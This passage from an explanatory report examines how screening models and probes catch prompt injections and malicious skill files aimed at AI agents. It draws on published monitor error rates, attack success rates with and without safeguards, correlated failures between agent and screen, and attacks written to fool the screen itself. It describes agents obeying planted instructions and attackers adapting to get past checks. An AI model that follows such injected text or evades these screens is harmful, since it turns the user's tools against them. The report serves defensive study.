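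SkillGate, an open-source tool (Yang, Fu and colleagues, *SkillGate*, 2026), intercepts a skill file before it reaches the agent and checks it against 530 text patterns. The patterns cover actions such as reading stored passwords or sending files to an outside server. If nothing matches, SkillGate approves the file without using a language model.

If something matches, SkillGate copies the matching text with 500 characters on either side. It sends up to 20 of these excerpts, totaling at most 8,000 characters, to GPT-5.4 mini. The model labels the file safe, suspicious or malicious and gives a confidence score. SkillGate then allows the file, issues a warning, sets the file aside for a person to review or blocks it, and records the decision.

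Yang and colleagues tested this on 1,500 real skill files and 150 malicious ones that researchers had made by hand. They also tried the patterns and the language model separately.

| Method | Recall | False positive rate | Files sent to the model |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Patterns alone | 90.0% | 27.1% | 0 |
| Model reads every file | 80.4% | 1.8% | 1,650 |
| SkillGate | 76.9% | 1.1% | 540 |

SkillGate used 77% fewer tokens than sending every file to the model in full. A file that matched no pattern took about 0.14 seconds and one that went to the model took 2.2 seconds. The average was 0.8 seconds, which is a small delay for an installation. However, SkillGate's recall was slightly lower than the model achieved by reading every file.

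The patterns missed 15 of the 150 malicious files, so SkillGate approved those without sending them to the model. The model then cleared about 20 of the 135 that the patterns had caught. An attacker who knew the patterns could try to avoid them all, but Yang and colleagues assume that the attacker doesn't know SkillGate is in use. Recall could also differ on real attacks, since the malicious test files were artificial. False alarms ranged from 7 to 24 across three runs because the model didn't always classify the same file the same way.

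A Cisco scanner that used the same language model on every file had a recall of only 18%. Yang and colleagues attribute this to how the scanner combines the model's judgment with its own cautious rules. As with SocketAI and IntelGuard, the way a tool uses a model can matter as much as the choice of model.

### What the code brings in later

The command to install tzdata gives the screen only the package's name, and the package may depend on others that the forum thread doesn't mention. Guo and colleagues cite an estimate that the average npm package implicitly trusts 79 packages from other developers. To approve the installation properly, a screen would have to read every file the command installs.

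The screen also has to check packages before installation begins, because an npm package can include scripts that run automatically during installation with all of the user's permissions. In Guo and colleagues' collection, 72% of the malicious packages used these scripts. In 21%, the attack was entirely in the installation commands rather than the package's code files. Guo and colleagues advise organisations to consider turning off installation scripts for untrusted packages. The screen could then inspect a downloaded package before any of its code runs, although some legitimate packages need their scripts to work.

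Skill files have a similar problem. When a developer installs one from the command line, SkillGate checks the package's text documents together. If a document contains an instruction to run a script stored in a separate file, approving the document doesn't establish what the script does.

A package can also change after a screen has approved it. Ryan and colleagues report that on 31 March 2026, attackers modified litellm, a popular Python package, to steal passwords and access keys. The attack affected an estimated 40,000 downloads. A snippet that installed the latest version would have looked the same the day before the attack, when it was harmless. In June 2026, Mozilla demonstrated more generally that a code repository can appear clean and still lead an agent to run harmful code.

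An approval should therefore apply to an exact version of each file. Software can record a hash (a short code calculated from a file's contents) and refuse to run the file if its hash has changed. Coding agents often skip this check. Running downloaded code without verifying it was one of the main types of insecure behaviour that Kozak and colleagues observed. A matching hash shows only that the file hasn't changed since it was screened, so it doesn't correct any mistake the screen made. If a program downloads new instructions each time it runs, the software has to check each download separately.

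## How often do screening models catch attacks, and how often do they raise false alarms?

In published tests, the best screening models catch almost all attacks and flag fewer than 1% of harmless items. In everyday use, most of their flags would still be false alarms, because agents encounter so few attacks. The models may also miss more attacks than they do in tests, because most tests use attacks collected in advance, while a real attacker can keep looking for one that the screen misses.

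### Operator's monitor

In January 2025, OpenAI published error rates for the monitor that watched Operator's screen. The monitor caught 76 of 77 prompt injection attempts (99%) from red-teaming sessions, in which testers try to make a product misbehave. The one it missed was a borderline case that Operator didn't fall for. The monitor also flagged 46 of 13,704 harmless screens from normal use, a false positive rate of 0.34%.

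The recall figure is rough because it comes from only 77 attempts. A monitor that caught 93% of such attacks in the long run would still do at least this well in about one in 40 tests of this size.

OpenAI also gives a precision of 90%, which seems to conflict with the other figures. If the 76 catches and 46 false alarms came from the same test, precision would be 76 out of 122, or 62%. A precision of 90% implies only about eight false alarms, so OpenAI presumably calculated it on a smaller set of harmless examples. Precision depends on how many harmless examples the tester includes, so both figures can be correct, but neither applies to everyday use.

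OpenAI had recently raised the monitor's recall from 79% to 99% in a day, after testers discovered new attacks during one session. This is good evidence that a company can update a separate screen quickly. But the 79% is probably a better guide to how the monitor would do against unfamiliar attacks, since it dates from before the update. OpenAI doesn't say whether the attacks that prompted the update were among the 77.

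### Why most flags are false alarms

If one screen in 10,000 contains an attack, about 100 of every million screens Operator looks at will contain one. The monitor would catch 99 of them, but it would also flag 0.34% of the 999,900 harmless screens, or about 3,400 false alarms. Only about 3% of the flags would be for real attacks.

In general, if p is the share of items that contain an attack, r is the recall and f is the false positive rate, then

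precision = p·r / (p·r + (1 − p)·f)

The table applies this formula to Operator's monitor.

| Screens that contain an attack | Share of flags that are real | False alarms per attack caught |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 in 100 | 75% | 0.3 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 23% | 3.4 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3% | 34 |
| 8 in a million | 0.2% | about 420 |

The last row uses the rate at which Khodayari and colleagues found planted instructions in a public archive of web pages. An agent that reads email from strangers could encounter attacks far more often, and one that reads only a company's internal documents might never encounter any.

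Users may care more about how often a false alarm interrupts a task. If Operator looks at 50 harmless screens, each with a 0.336% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − 0.00336)^50, or about 15%. This assumes the screens are independent, but successive screenshots often show nearly the same page, so false alarms would probably cluster and affect fewer tasks than that.

A screen with 3% precision can still be worth using. If a user needs ten seconds to dismiss a warning, 34 false alarms take less than six minutes for each attack caught, which is a short time to spend preventing the theft of the user's email. But this only works if the user still reads the warnings after so many false alarms, so precision matters most for screens that pause and ask a person.

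If one screen in 10,000 contains an attack, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.01% for half of the flags to be real. Operator's rate is about 34 times as high. A screening model that raises no false alarms on n harmless items could still have an actual false positive rate as high as about 3/n (at the usual 95% confidence level). To show that its model's rate is no higher than 0.01%, a developer would therefore need about 30,000 harmless screens with no false alarms, more than twice as many as OpenAI used.

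### Testing the screen and the agent together

Anthropic usually reports how often attacks succeed with and without its safeguards, rather than how often its classifiers flag them. Its November 2025 test of the Claude browser extension covered four models, including Opus 4.5.

| Model | Model only | With old safeguards | With improved safeguards |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
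| Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

The old safeguards prevented 5% to 22% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, and the improved ones prevented 80% to 86%. Anthropic made roughly 2,200 to 3,200 attempts for each figure and counted only the attacks that the model encountered.

These percentages combine the classifiers' accuracy with the agent's response to a flag. Let a be the success rate without safeguards. Let r be the share of otherwise successful attacks that the classifiers flag, and let q be the share of those flagged attacks that the agent obeys anyway. Then

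success rate with safeguards = a × (1 − r × (1 − q))

For Sonnet 4 with the improved safeguards, r × (1 − q) is about 0.86. This could mean that the classifiers flagged 86% of these attacks and the agent never obeyed a flagged one, or that they flagged every attack and the agent still obeyed 14%. The test can't distinguish these cases, but if flags never make the agent more likely to obey, the classifiers must have caught at least 86% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked on Sonnet 4.

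For the same reason, the old safeguards are hard to judge. Their classifiers may have missed most attacks, or they may have caught most of them but the flags had little effect on the agent. Because the improved safeguards changed both the classifiers and the response to a flag, a developer who copied only the classifiers might get much less protection.

### Newer Claude models

Anthropic now publishes similar comparisons in its system cards, the safety and capability reports that accompany new models. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 appeared in July, and the card for Fable 5.1 appeared later that year. In both cards, the coding and computer use tests use Shade, an automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan. Shade makes 200 attempts per scenario. The browser test uses attacks by professional testers, with ten attempts per scenario.

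The table gives the share of attack attempts that succeeded, followed by the number of scenarios in which at least one succeeded. All the models could reason before acting. The safeguards in the coding and computer-use tests are Anthropic's probes, which screen tool output. The browser test uses auto mode, which adds a check on actions.

| Test | Model | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---:|---:|
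| Coding, July card | Opus 4.8 | 7.03%; 23 of 40 | 2.09%; 15 of 40 |
| | Opus 5 | 0.56%; 13 of 40 | 0.18%; 4 of 40 |
| Coding, later card | Opus 5 | 2.68%; 27 of 40 | 0.39%; 11 of 40 |
| | Fable 5.1 | 9.26%; 31 of 40 | 2.05%; 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | Opus 5 | 90.93%; 40 of 40 | 18.21%; 40 of 40 |
| | Fable 5.1 | 56.87%; 38 of 40 | 12.80%; 36 of 40 |
| Computer use, July card | Opus 4.8 | 7.14%; 7 of 14 | 5.11%; 8 of 14 |
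| | Opus 5 | 0.54%; 1 of 14 | 0.25%; 1 of 14 |
| Computer use, later card | Fable 5.1 | 0.07%; 2 of 14 | 0.07%; 2 of 14 |
| Browser, July card | Opus 4.8 | 31.5%; 81 of 129 | 0.08%; 1 of 129 |
| | Opus 5 | 3.70%; 11 of 129 | 0%; 0 of 129 |
| Browser, later card | Fable 5.1 | 2.64%; 10 of 110 | 0%; 0 of 110 |

Anthropic released Fable 5.1's successor on 9 November, according to the company's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

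In the coding tests in the table, the probes prevented 68% to 85% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. Against the stronger attacker, which Gray Swan trained for longer and on more varied attacks, they prevented 78% for Fable 5.1 and 80% for Opus 5. The probes did about as well as before, and far more attacks got through mainly because the agents had become much easier to fool.

The probes helped Sonnet 5, a model missing from the table, much less. Against the stronger attacker, they reduced its attack success rate only from 19.47% to 15.76%, preventing about a fifth of the successful attacks. Sonnet 5 was the safest of the four models in that test without probes, but Fable 5.1 was safer with them. Anthropic doesn't explain the difference. Sonnet 5 may resist the obvious attacks by itself, leaving only those that are hardest to detect. It may also respond differently to a flag.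 Either way, a developer who measures a screen with one agent can't assume it will help another as much.

The probes also helped less in computer use. For Opus 4.8, they reduced successful attacks by only about 28%, and the number of scenarios with at least one successful attack rose from seven to eight, probably by chance. For Fable 5.1, two of 2,800 attempts succeeded both with and without probes, which is too few to show any effect.

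#### Attempts and scenarios

Counting successes per attempt and per scenario can give very different impressions. With probes, 2.09% of coding attempts against Opus 4.8 succeeded, and at least one attempt succeeded in 15 of the 40 scenarios. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, 200 attempts per scenario would have produced a success in about 39 of them. The successes were concentrated in certain scenarios, so an agent's risk depends heavily on what it is doing and what it can reach.

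The scenario count is more relevant when an attacker can keep trying. VentureBeat reports that 17.8% of single attempts succeeded against an earlier model, Opus 4.6, in computer use without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. The last two percentages match 11 and 8 scenarios out of 14, the number in Anthropic's later computer-use tests.

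#### The effect of other safeguards

The results for Fable 5.1 partly describe a different model. Anthropic runs separate classifiers to stop people from using its models for hacking or biological weapons, and when one blocks a request, an older model may answer instead. In the test with the stronger attacker, Opus 4.8 answered about 64% of the requests meant for Fable 5.1. Anthropic found that all the successful attacks were on those requests, and none were on the 2,826 that Fable 5.1 answered itself.

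Fable 5.1 may still be vulnerable, because the classifiers decided which requests it answered and may have sent the more dangerous attacks to Opus 4.8. Users get whichever model answers, so the combined rate is the relevant one for them. A safeguard against misuse made the agent more vulnerable to injection, and Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact.

The same arrangement helps explain why Opus 5 has two sets of coding results. The later card counts answers from the older model, which handled 57% of the Opus 5 requests that received a valid response. With those answers included, the success rate without probes was 2.68%, compared with 0.56% in July.

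#### Zero successes in the browser

No attack succeeded against Opus 5 or Fable 5.1 in the browser tests with auto mode on. That result covers the whole system, so it doesn't show how many attacks the screening probes caught. The action check may have stopped some that the probes missed. Anthropic didn't report a browser result with the probes alone, although its Cowork product runs them even when auto mode is off.

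Attacks succeeded in none of the 110 scenarios, but by the 3/n rule they could still succeed in nearly 3% of similar ones. Even that limit is approximate, because the rule assumes a random sample and Anthropic chose these environments to ensure the model always met the attack.

The prompt-injection results in both cards also lack a false positive rate for the probes, so we can't tell how good the probes are as detectors. A probe that flagged every web page might reduce attacks just as much, but it would constantly give the agent needless warnings.

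### Figures for the agent alone

Some widely quoted figures measure the agent without a screen. OpenAI's report on Operator includes a separate test on 31 scenarios that had fooled earlier versions of the model. The agent was susceptible to 62% of them with no protection, 47% with only protective instructions in its prompt, and 23% after training. OpenAI reviewed the remaining failures by hand and found only one truly concerning, which the monitor caught. The 23% and the monitor's 99% recall were measured on different attacks, so they can't be combined into an attack success rate for the product.

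*GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports OpenAI's October 2026 figures for a newer model, GPT-6 Sol, which scored 99.99% against direct attacks and 97.13% against indirect ones. Cross presents these as scores for the model itself, so they aren't evidence about any screen OpenAI runs around it.

The figures that compare companies are harder to classify. Gray Swan runs a benchmark that it built with the UK AI Security Institute, its US counterpart and several AI developers, using attacks from its public competitions. In the July results, an attacker had a 3.1% chance of success against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on the first attempt and 20.0% within 15 attempts, compared with 2.0% within 15 attempts for Opus 5. In the later results, the 15-attempt figure was 1.0% for Fable 5.1 and 9.2% for Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most robust model from another company.

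Gray Swan tested the Claude models without their injection probes, so those figures measure the agent alone, except that misuse classifiers were active in the later round. It tested the other companies' models through their public services, which may include a screen, so the OpenAI and Google figures could reflect some protection beyond the agent itself.

### Research tests

Academic tests usually report recall and false positives for the screen itself. The table compares some of the screens from earlier sections and includes the precision each would have if one item in 10,000 contained an attack.

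| Screen | Recall | False positive rate | Precision at 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Operator's monitor | 99% | 0.34% | 2.9% |
| PromptArmor with GPT-4.1 | 99.9% | 0.56% | 1.8% |
| DataSentinel, as tested by Shi and colleagues | 51% | 0.1% | 4.9% |
| Prompt Guard 2, on English jailbreaks | 97.5% | 1% | 1.0% |
| Canary, with three inexpensive models | 98.6% | 0 of 295 | Anywhere from about 1% to 100% |

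The tests used different attacks and different kinds of items (screenshots, tool outputs or prompts), so the rows aren't a ranking. They do show that recall has little effect on precision when attacks are rare. DataSentinel misses half the attacks but has the highest calculable precision because it seldom flags harmless items. Canary raised no false alarms on 295 harmless items, but that sample is too small to show whether its flags would be mostly right or almost always wrong in everyday use.

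A single score can hide how many of a screen's alarms would be false when attacks are rare. BrowseSafe, Perplexity's classifier, had an F1 score of 0.905 on its own benchmark, BrowseSafe-Bench. If half the test pages were malicious and the classifier flagged 1% of the harmless ones, its recall would be about 83%. If only one page in 10,000 were malicious, a screen with the same recall and false-positive rate would have an F1 score below 0.02, and only about 0.8% of the pages it flagged would be malicious.

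A detector's score depends as much on the attacks in a benchmark as on the mix. *WAInjectBench* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on attacks against web agents. Some detectors were fairly good at recognising explicit instructions, but they largely failed when an attack contained none, or when it altered an image too slightly for a person to notice. This supports OpenAI's argument that a screen is weakest against text that looks like ordinary business. The same detectors would score much higher on a benchmark made up mostly of explicit commands.

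In *Indirect Prompt Injections*, Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) tested firewalls, which are simple filters on what the agent sends to a tool and what the tool returns. These filters stopped all or nearly all of the attacks on four public benchmarks, including AgentDojo. But the researchers also found that the benchmarks had weak attacks, flawed measures of success and programming errors, and that stronger attacks could get past the filters. PromptArmor's miss rate, 0.13% on AgentDojo, could therefore be far higher against a determined attacker.

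AI companies have run into the same limits. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the company's latest models already score too close to the maximum on commonly used robustness tests for those tests to show further progress. Anthropic stopped reporting an earlier Gray Swan benchmark for the same reason.

Gray Swan discovered that some runs labelled "without thinking" had let the model reason before acting, because a default setting had changed. The July card reported a computer-use rate of 0.39% for Opus 5 without reasoning or probes. The later card, with the setting corrected, reported 3.57%. The later test also included answers from the older model, so the correction may not account for the whole increase.

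### Fixed attacks and attackers who adapt

Recall on a fixed set of attacks tends to overstate how well a screen will do against a new attacker, so 99% recall doesn't mean that the next attacker has only a 1% chance of success. The developer may have trained the screen on the same attacks or similar ones. More importantly, the people who wrote them were usually trying to fool something else, often an agent with no screen, so they had no reason to make the attacks hard to detect. An adaptive attacker will try to evade the screen, and an attack that works once may work against every agent with the same screen.

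Models that were targets in Gray Swan's competitions usually do worse on the resulting benchmark than other models, because contestants tailored many of the attacks to them. Anthropic therefore now leaves those models out of its comparison. This makes the comparison fairer, but every remaining model faces attacks designed for other models and might do worse against attacks designed for it.

New attacks can also change a score. When Gray Swan added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to the benchmark, the chance that an attack would succeed against Opus 5 within 15 attempts rose from 2.0% to 4.8%. The later test also sent some requests to the older model, but the new material is probably the reason for the increase, because Anthropic found that sending requests to the older model did not affect the robustness of the two models it checked, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.

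The coding results changed far more. VentureBeat reports that in February 2026, all 200 attempts against Opus 4.6 in a coding environment failed, without any safeguards. In July, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* covered the browser test, in which no attacks succeeded, and noted that the result depended on auto mode. Gray Swan's stronger attacker then succeeded in 91% of coding attempts against Opus 5 without probes and in 18% with them. This doesn't contradict the browser result, because coding and browsing are different tasks and the coding test had no action check. It does show that a low success rate for one attacker is weak evidence that another will also fail.

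*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., 2025) similarly found that stronger attacks that adapt to a defence can get past most published defences.

Anthropic's tests are only partly adaptive. Gray Swan trained both versions of Shade on the same 40 coding scenarios but against earlier Claude models, then ran them unchanged against newer ones. In the browser test, professional testers developed the attacks against Opus 4.7. Neither card describes an attacker who practised against the probes and revised each attempt to avoid a flag. This may be why the probes held up well against the stronger version of Shade, which was trained to fool agents but not screens. Someone who could practise against the probes might get well above 12.80% with Fable 5.1.

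In other ways the tests exaggerate the danger. Shade had already trained on the exact scenarios in the test and got 200 attempts at each. Someone planting text on a website usually doesn't know which agent will read it or what its user has asked for, and repeated attempts give the company more chances to notice. Anthropic calls the stronger test highly permissive and doesn't expect real attackers to have the same advantages. The rates from that test are best treated as stress-test results, not as a forecast of how often a programmer's agent will obey instructions planted in a forum reply.

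Fixed test sets are still useful because they are easy to rerun, so a developer can check that an update to catch new attacks hasn't made the screen miss old ones. They also let a developer compare two screens on the same material. A fixed set of harmless pages from real use works well for measuring false alarms, since owners of ordinary websites don't change their pages to get them flagged. The developer does need to add new pages regularly, because a false positive rate measured on last year's pages may be too low once more sites include notes for AI agents.

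## What are the limits of using one model to check another?

A screen that misses 10% of attacks makes an agent ten times safer only if the attacks it misses are no more likely than average to fool the agent. That may not hold, because the same text might well fool both models. Attackers can also target the screen itself, which may be less capable than the agent and often checks pages without access to the user's request.

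### Shared mistakes

Let p be the probability that an attack makes the agent obey, q the probability that the screen misses it, and r the correlation between the two failures. (In earlier formulas, r stood for recall.) Then

P(both fail) = pq + r × √(p(1 − p) × q(1 − q))

If the failures are independent, r is 0 and the probability that both models fail is pq. When each model fails on 10% of attacks, both fail on 1% if their failures are independent and on 5.5% if r is 0.5. The screen therefore stops 90% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded if failures are independent, but only 45% if r is 0.5. Both models can't fail together more often than either fails alone, so a screen that misses only 1% of attacks lets at most 1% succeed, whatever the correlation.

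Two studies from 2025 suggest that language models' mistakes are far from independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 349 models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions and 71 models on another 14,042. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time in the larger group and 60% in the smaller one. Random choices would have matched 13% and 33% of the time. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did accurate models from different companies. When the researchers used one model to mark another's answers, the marking model accepted wrong answers that it would have given itself, and so overrated weaker models.

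Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity as

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

where c_obs is how often two models' answers agree and c_exp is how often they would agree if they were independent but equally accurate. A κ of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means complete agreement. Nine models then marked free-text answers from 39 models to 8,707 exam questions, without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy. One large Qwen model, for example, marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's. On the multiple-choice version of the same questions, the Llama model was the better of the two, by 51% to 41%. Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models with others of similar ability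 from different developers, and found that the more capable models made more similar mistakes.

These results apply only partly to screening. Kim and colleagues' figures cover only questions that both models got wrong, so they don't show how often two models fail on the same item, and 60% is not a value for r. Goel and colleagues' measure is closer to what a developer needs, but it comes from multiple-choice exams. Both studies also gave all the models the same questions, whereas an agent is trying to finish a task and its screen only has to say whether a text contains an attack. PromptArmor showed that this difference matters a lot, because GPT-4.1 recognised nearly all of the attacks that it would often have obeyed as an agent.

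Zhang and colleagues tested this more broadly in October 2026 with BrowseSafe++, a larger version of their benchmark built mostly from injections found on real websites. They ran 15 models both as agents and as screens on the same pages. When a model obeyed an injection as an agent, it flagged the same injection as a screen 74% of the time. The published scores imply that these models caught about 79% of all the injections on average, so they were only slightly worse at recognising injections they had obeyed than at recognising injections in general. The comparison is rough, because models that obeyed more often count for more in the 74%. The models also often flagged harmless pages. GPT-6 Astra, which had the best overall scores of the general models, flagged about 14% to 15% of them.

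Small models also seem to fail almost independently. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) tested 210 injections on three small classifiers and two small agents. The attacks that a classifier missed worked on the agents about as often as those it caught. With the larger version of Meta's Prompt Guard 2 and the larger agent, 44% of the missed attacks worked and 37% of the caught ones did, a correlation of about 0.07 between a miss and a successful attack. This near-independence helped little in practice, because the classifier missed more than half of the attacks, including 60% of those that worked.

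#### Adding more checkers

The correlation is higher when two models do the same job. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested four AI judges and a set of 174 text-matching rules on 560 dangerous agent actions. Two of the judges, both Claude models, each missed 10.5% of the actions. If their errors were independent, 1.1% of the actions would have got past both judges, but 5.2% did, a correlation of about 0.43. Pairing judges from different companies brought no clear advantage. The rules alone missed 13.4%, but combined with one of the Claude judges they missed only 1.3%, almost exactly the rate expected if their errors were independent. Rules and language models fail for different reasons, so each covers some of the other's gaps. The rules still missed 53% of the dangerous actions in areas they weren't written to cover.

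Yang tested action checks, so the numbers could differ for screens that read web pages. Still, they suggest that a developer who already has one AI check should be cautious about paying for a second of the same kind. A check's own accuracy is a poor guide to how much it will add to existing checks. When Yang added a set of rules for cloud services, the rules missed 20% fewer actions, but any three of the judges together had already caught all the additional actions.

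Voting has the same problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, and found an average correlation of 0.39 between their errors. A standard formula gives the number of independent votes that k correlated votes are worth:

k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Nine judges with r = 0.39 are worth about 2.2 independent votes, and adding more judges could not raise that above 2.6. The best single judge did about as well as the whole panel or better. If the three inexpensive models in GitHub Next's Canary were this closely correlated, they would be worth about 1.7 votes. That figure is only an illustration, because people also disagree about many of Kohli's questions, and models' errors on planted instructions may be more or less correlated than their errors on those questions.

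#### Attackers can raise the correlation

The value of r depends on the attacks as well as the models. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe a public contest in which 464 people attacked 13 models. They then tried a selection of the successful attacks on every model. The 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, worked on each of the others 44% to 81% of the time. None of the attacks that had beaten the much weaker Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. An attack that fools a strong agent may therefore be more likely than most to fool a weaker screen. This is an inference, because the contestants were attacking agents and had no reason to hide from a screen.

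An adaptive attacker can look for text that gets past both models at once. Yang warns that independence measured on a fixed set of actions gives no protection against this kind of attack.

Measuring r is also hardest for the best screens. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) points out that if a jailbreak defence almost never fails, the data can't show whether its failures coincide with another's. A screen that misses one attack in 1,000 would miss about ten in a test of 10,000, too few to tell whether the agent is especially likely to obey the attacks that get through. *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (2026) calls it a key unanswered question whether an agent's layers of protection fail independently enough to give real assurance.

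Developers can reduce the correlation by making the screen work differently from the agent, which doesn't always require a different model. Zhang and colleagues gave each page to their models as HTML, as simplified text and as a structured outline. OpenAI's small open model, GPT-OSS 20B, caught 74% of the attacks in its best format, and 88% when a flag in any of the three formats counted. But counting any flag also increases false alarms, and this model already flagged between 15% and 35% of harmless pages in a single format.

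### The screen as a target

A screening model has to read the hostile text, as Willison pointed out within days of naming prompt injection. Security researchers have since found malware containing text addressed to AI reviewers, including an npm package that The Hacker News (2025) reported on.

Biswas took about 210 attacks and added a sentence to each that addressed the screening model. A general language model with seven billion parameters, working as the screen, missed 71% of the original attacks and 81% of the altered ones. Two small classifiers missed fewer attacks after the change. The miss rate fell from 56% to 4% for Prompt Guard 2 and from 68% to 19% for ProtectAI's classifier.

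The classifiers don't follow instructions, so the added sentence couldn't direct them, and its commanding tone made the text look more like the attacks in their training data. Their sensitivity to that tone also causes over-defence. The language model was the better detector overall, but the attacker could exploit its ability to follow instructions. It is a small model by current standards, and a larger one might resist better. OpenAI's results for gpt-oss-safeguard are a reason not to assume so, since training those models to apply written policies made them somewhat worse at prioritising the system message.

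A fooled screen does much less damage than a fooled agent if the screen has no tools and the software accepts only "safe" or "unsafe" from it. A hostile page can then cause only a wrong verdict, which lets the page reach the agent, as it would have without a screen. This only works if the software discards everything else the screen writes. If a developer passes the screen's explanation to the agent, perhaps to make a warning more useful, an attacker can reach the agent through the screen.

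A wrong verdict can still do harm if the product relies on it. A company might stop asking users to approve certain steps because a screen has checked the page. If the screen missed an attack, the user would be worse off than with no screen. Attackers can also cause false alarms deliberately. Text addressed to AI systems makes small classifiers more likely to flag a page, so someone could add it to a useful page to get the page blocked. In the running example, one malicious reply could keep the advice about tzdata from every agent whose screen withholds the whole thread.

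### A cheaper screen may understand less

Developers usually want the screen to be faster and cheaper than the agent, because it has to read everything the agent reads. An attacker could exploit the resulting difference in capability with text that the agent can interpret but the screen can't.

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, proved that in the worst case no fast filter can close the gap. Their main theorem concerns a filter that reads prompts before a language model does. It starts from any source of harmless prompts, provided that the source is varied enough. There then exist a source of hostile prompts, about as quick to run, and a language model with two properties:

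- The hostile prompts can make the model produce harmful output.
- No filter that runs significantly faster than the model can tell the hostile prompts from the harmless ones.

If a filter can't tell hostile prompts from harmless ones, it must flag both at nearly the same rate. A filter that flags 1% of harmless prompts would then catch only about 1% of hostile ones, and it could catch more only by blocking more harmless prompts.

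The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, meaning cryptographic problems that are quick to create but take a known minimum amount of computation to solve. Most cryptographers consider this plausible, but nobody has proved it. The proof also assumes that the filter can't inspect the model's internal workings. The filter's developers may try prompts on the model while they build the filter, but they don't have full access to the model's weights or architecture.

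Under other assumptions, Ball and colleagues also prove that even much slower filters fail if the model itself cooperates with the attacker. They prove limits on filters that rewrite prompts instead of rejecting them too, which matters for designs that try to clean a page before the agent reads it.

The theorem is much less informative about ordinary web content. It proves that filtering fails for at least one model, not every model, and the researchers accept that the one they construct may behave in a contrived way. They don't show that any commercial agent is like it. An attacker who plants text on a website has to target the agents people actually use. The theorem also gives no error rate for real attacks, most of which are crude and repetitive. A fast screen can catch nearly all of those and still fail against the prompts in the proof.

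Ball and colleagues reply that weaknesses in cryptography that looked artificial have often turned into real ones. Their example is a flaw in Ethereum's smart contracts that seemed theoretical until someone used it in 2016 to steal more than $60 million. Such cases are a good reason not to promise that a screen will catch everything, but a weaker reason to expect a particular screen to do badly.

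They also argue that a filter as powerful as the model would be pointless, because people could simply use the filter instead. This makes sense for the untrustworthy model they consider, but it doesn't apply as well when the developer trusts the agent and the risk is that a web page might mislead it. Running the same model a second time as a screen can help, because models often flag attacks they would obey in the middle of a task. Probes also fall outside the theorem's assumptions, because they read the agent's internal activations.

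#### How small screens do in practice

Tests so far show that a small screening model can be very good at a task it was trained for. Zhang and colleagues trained two detectors with 0.8 billion parameters each, one for text and one for screenshots. The text detector's F1 score was 0.93 to 0.98, depending on the page format, compared with 0.91 to 0.92 for GPT-6 Astra. It cost about $0.18 per 1,000 pages, while the leading general models cost between $19 and $181.

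The detector had an advantage because it had trained on 29,500 pairs of pages from the same benchmark. To choose the pages, the researchers had three large models judge each one twice, and kept only those judged to contain an injection at least four times out of six. The benchmark therefore mostly leaves out attacks that large models fail to recognise. The test shows that a small model can learn to spot attacks that larger models already spot, but not how well either would do on subtler ones.

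*AgentTrust* (2026) reports a similar pattern for models that judge an agent's actions. Even a small model caught about as many dangerous actions as larger ones, and using a more capable model mainly reduced false alarms.

A common compromise is to screen everything with a smaller model and send only doubtful cases to a larger one. Biswas found that the classifiers gave the attacks they missed average scores of roughly 0.001 to 0.007 out of 1, so a system that passed on only borderline scores would never have sent them to the larger model. The low scores are partly a result of the test, which set the thresholds at 0.028 or below, so any missed attack had to score less than that. But most were well under the threshold. Many of the attacks also asked for odd but harmless-looking changes, such as answering in another language, and Meta designed Prompt Guard 2 for more explicit commands. A developer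 could get around the problem by sending the larger model some cases regardless of their score, such as every page from an unfamiliar site.

### What the screen doesn't know about the task

Even a very capable screen sometimes can't judge a message from its text alone, because the same message can be an attack on one user and a normal request to another. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) demonstrates this with 8,400 emails, some of which claim that the agent has permission to act. Whether that claim is false depends on what the user has authorised. If the agent may only read and summarise, it shouldn't follow an emailed instruction to send something, but perhaps it should if it is free to deal with requests.

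Meta's two generations of Prompt Guard barely distinguished the emails that claimed authority from neutral ones, with AUCs of 0.43 and 0.59 (0.5 is chance). This is weak evidence about larger models, which might easily detect such claims but would still need another way to check whether they were true.

Lack of context causes false alarms too. In an example from *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026), a user asks an agent to update a password and pay a bill, and a detector blocks the harmless message confirming the password change. That message would be alarming if nobody had asked for the change, so a detector given the user's request could avoid this mistake. Some detectors in the study flagged a fifth of all harmless tool outputs at their default settings.

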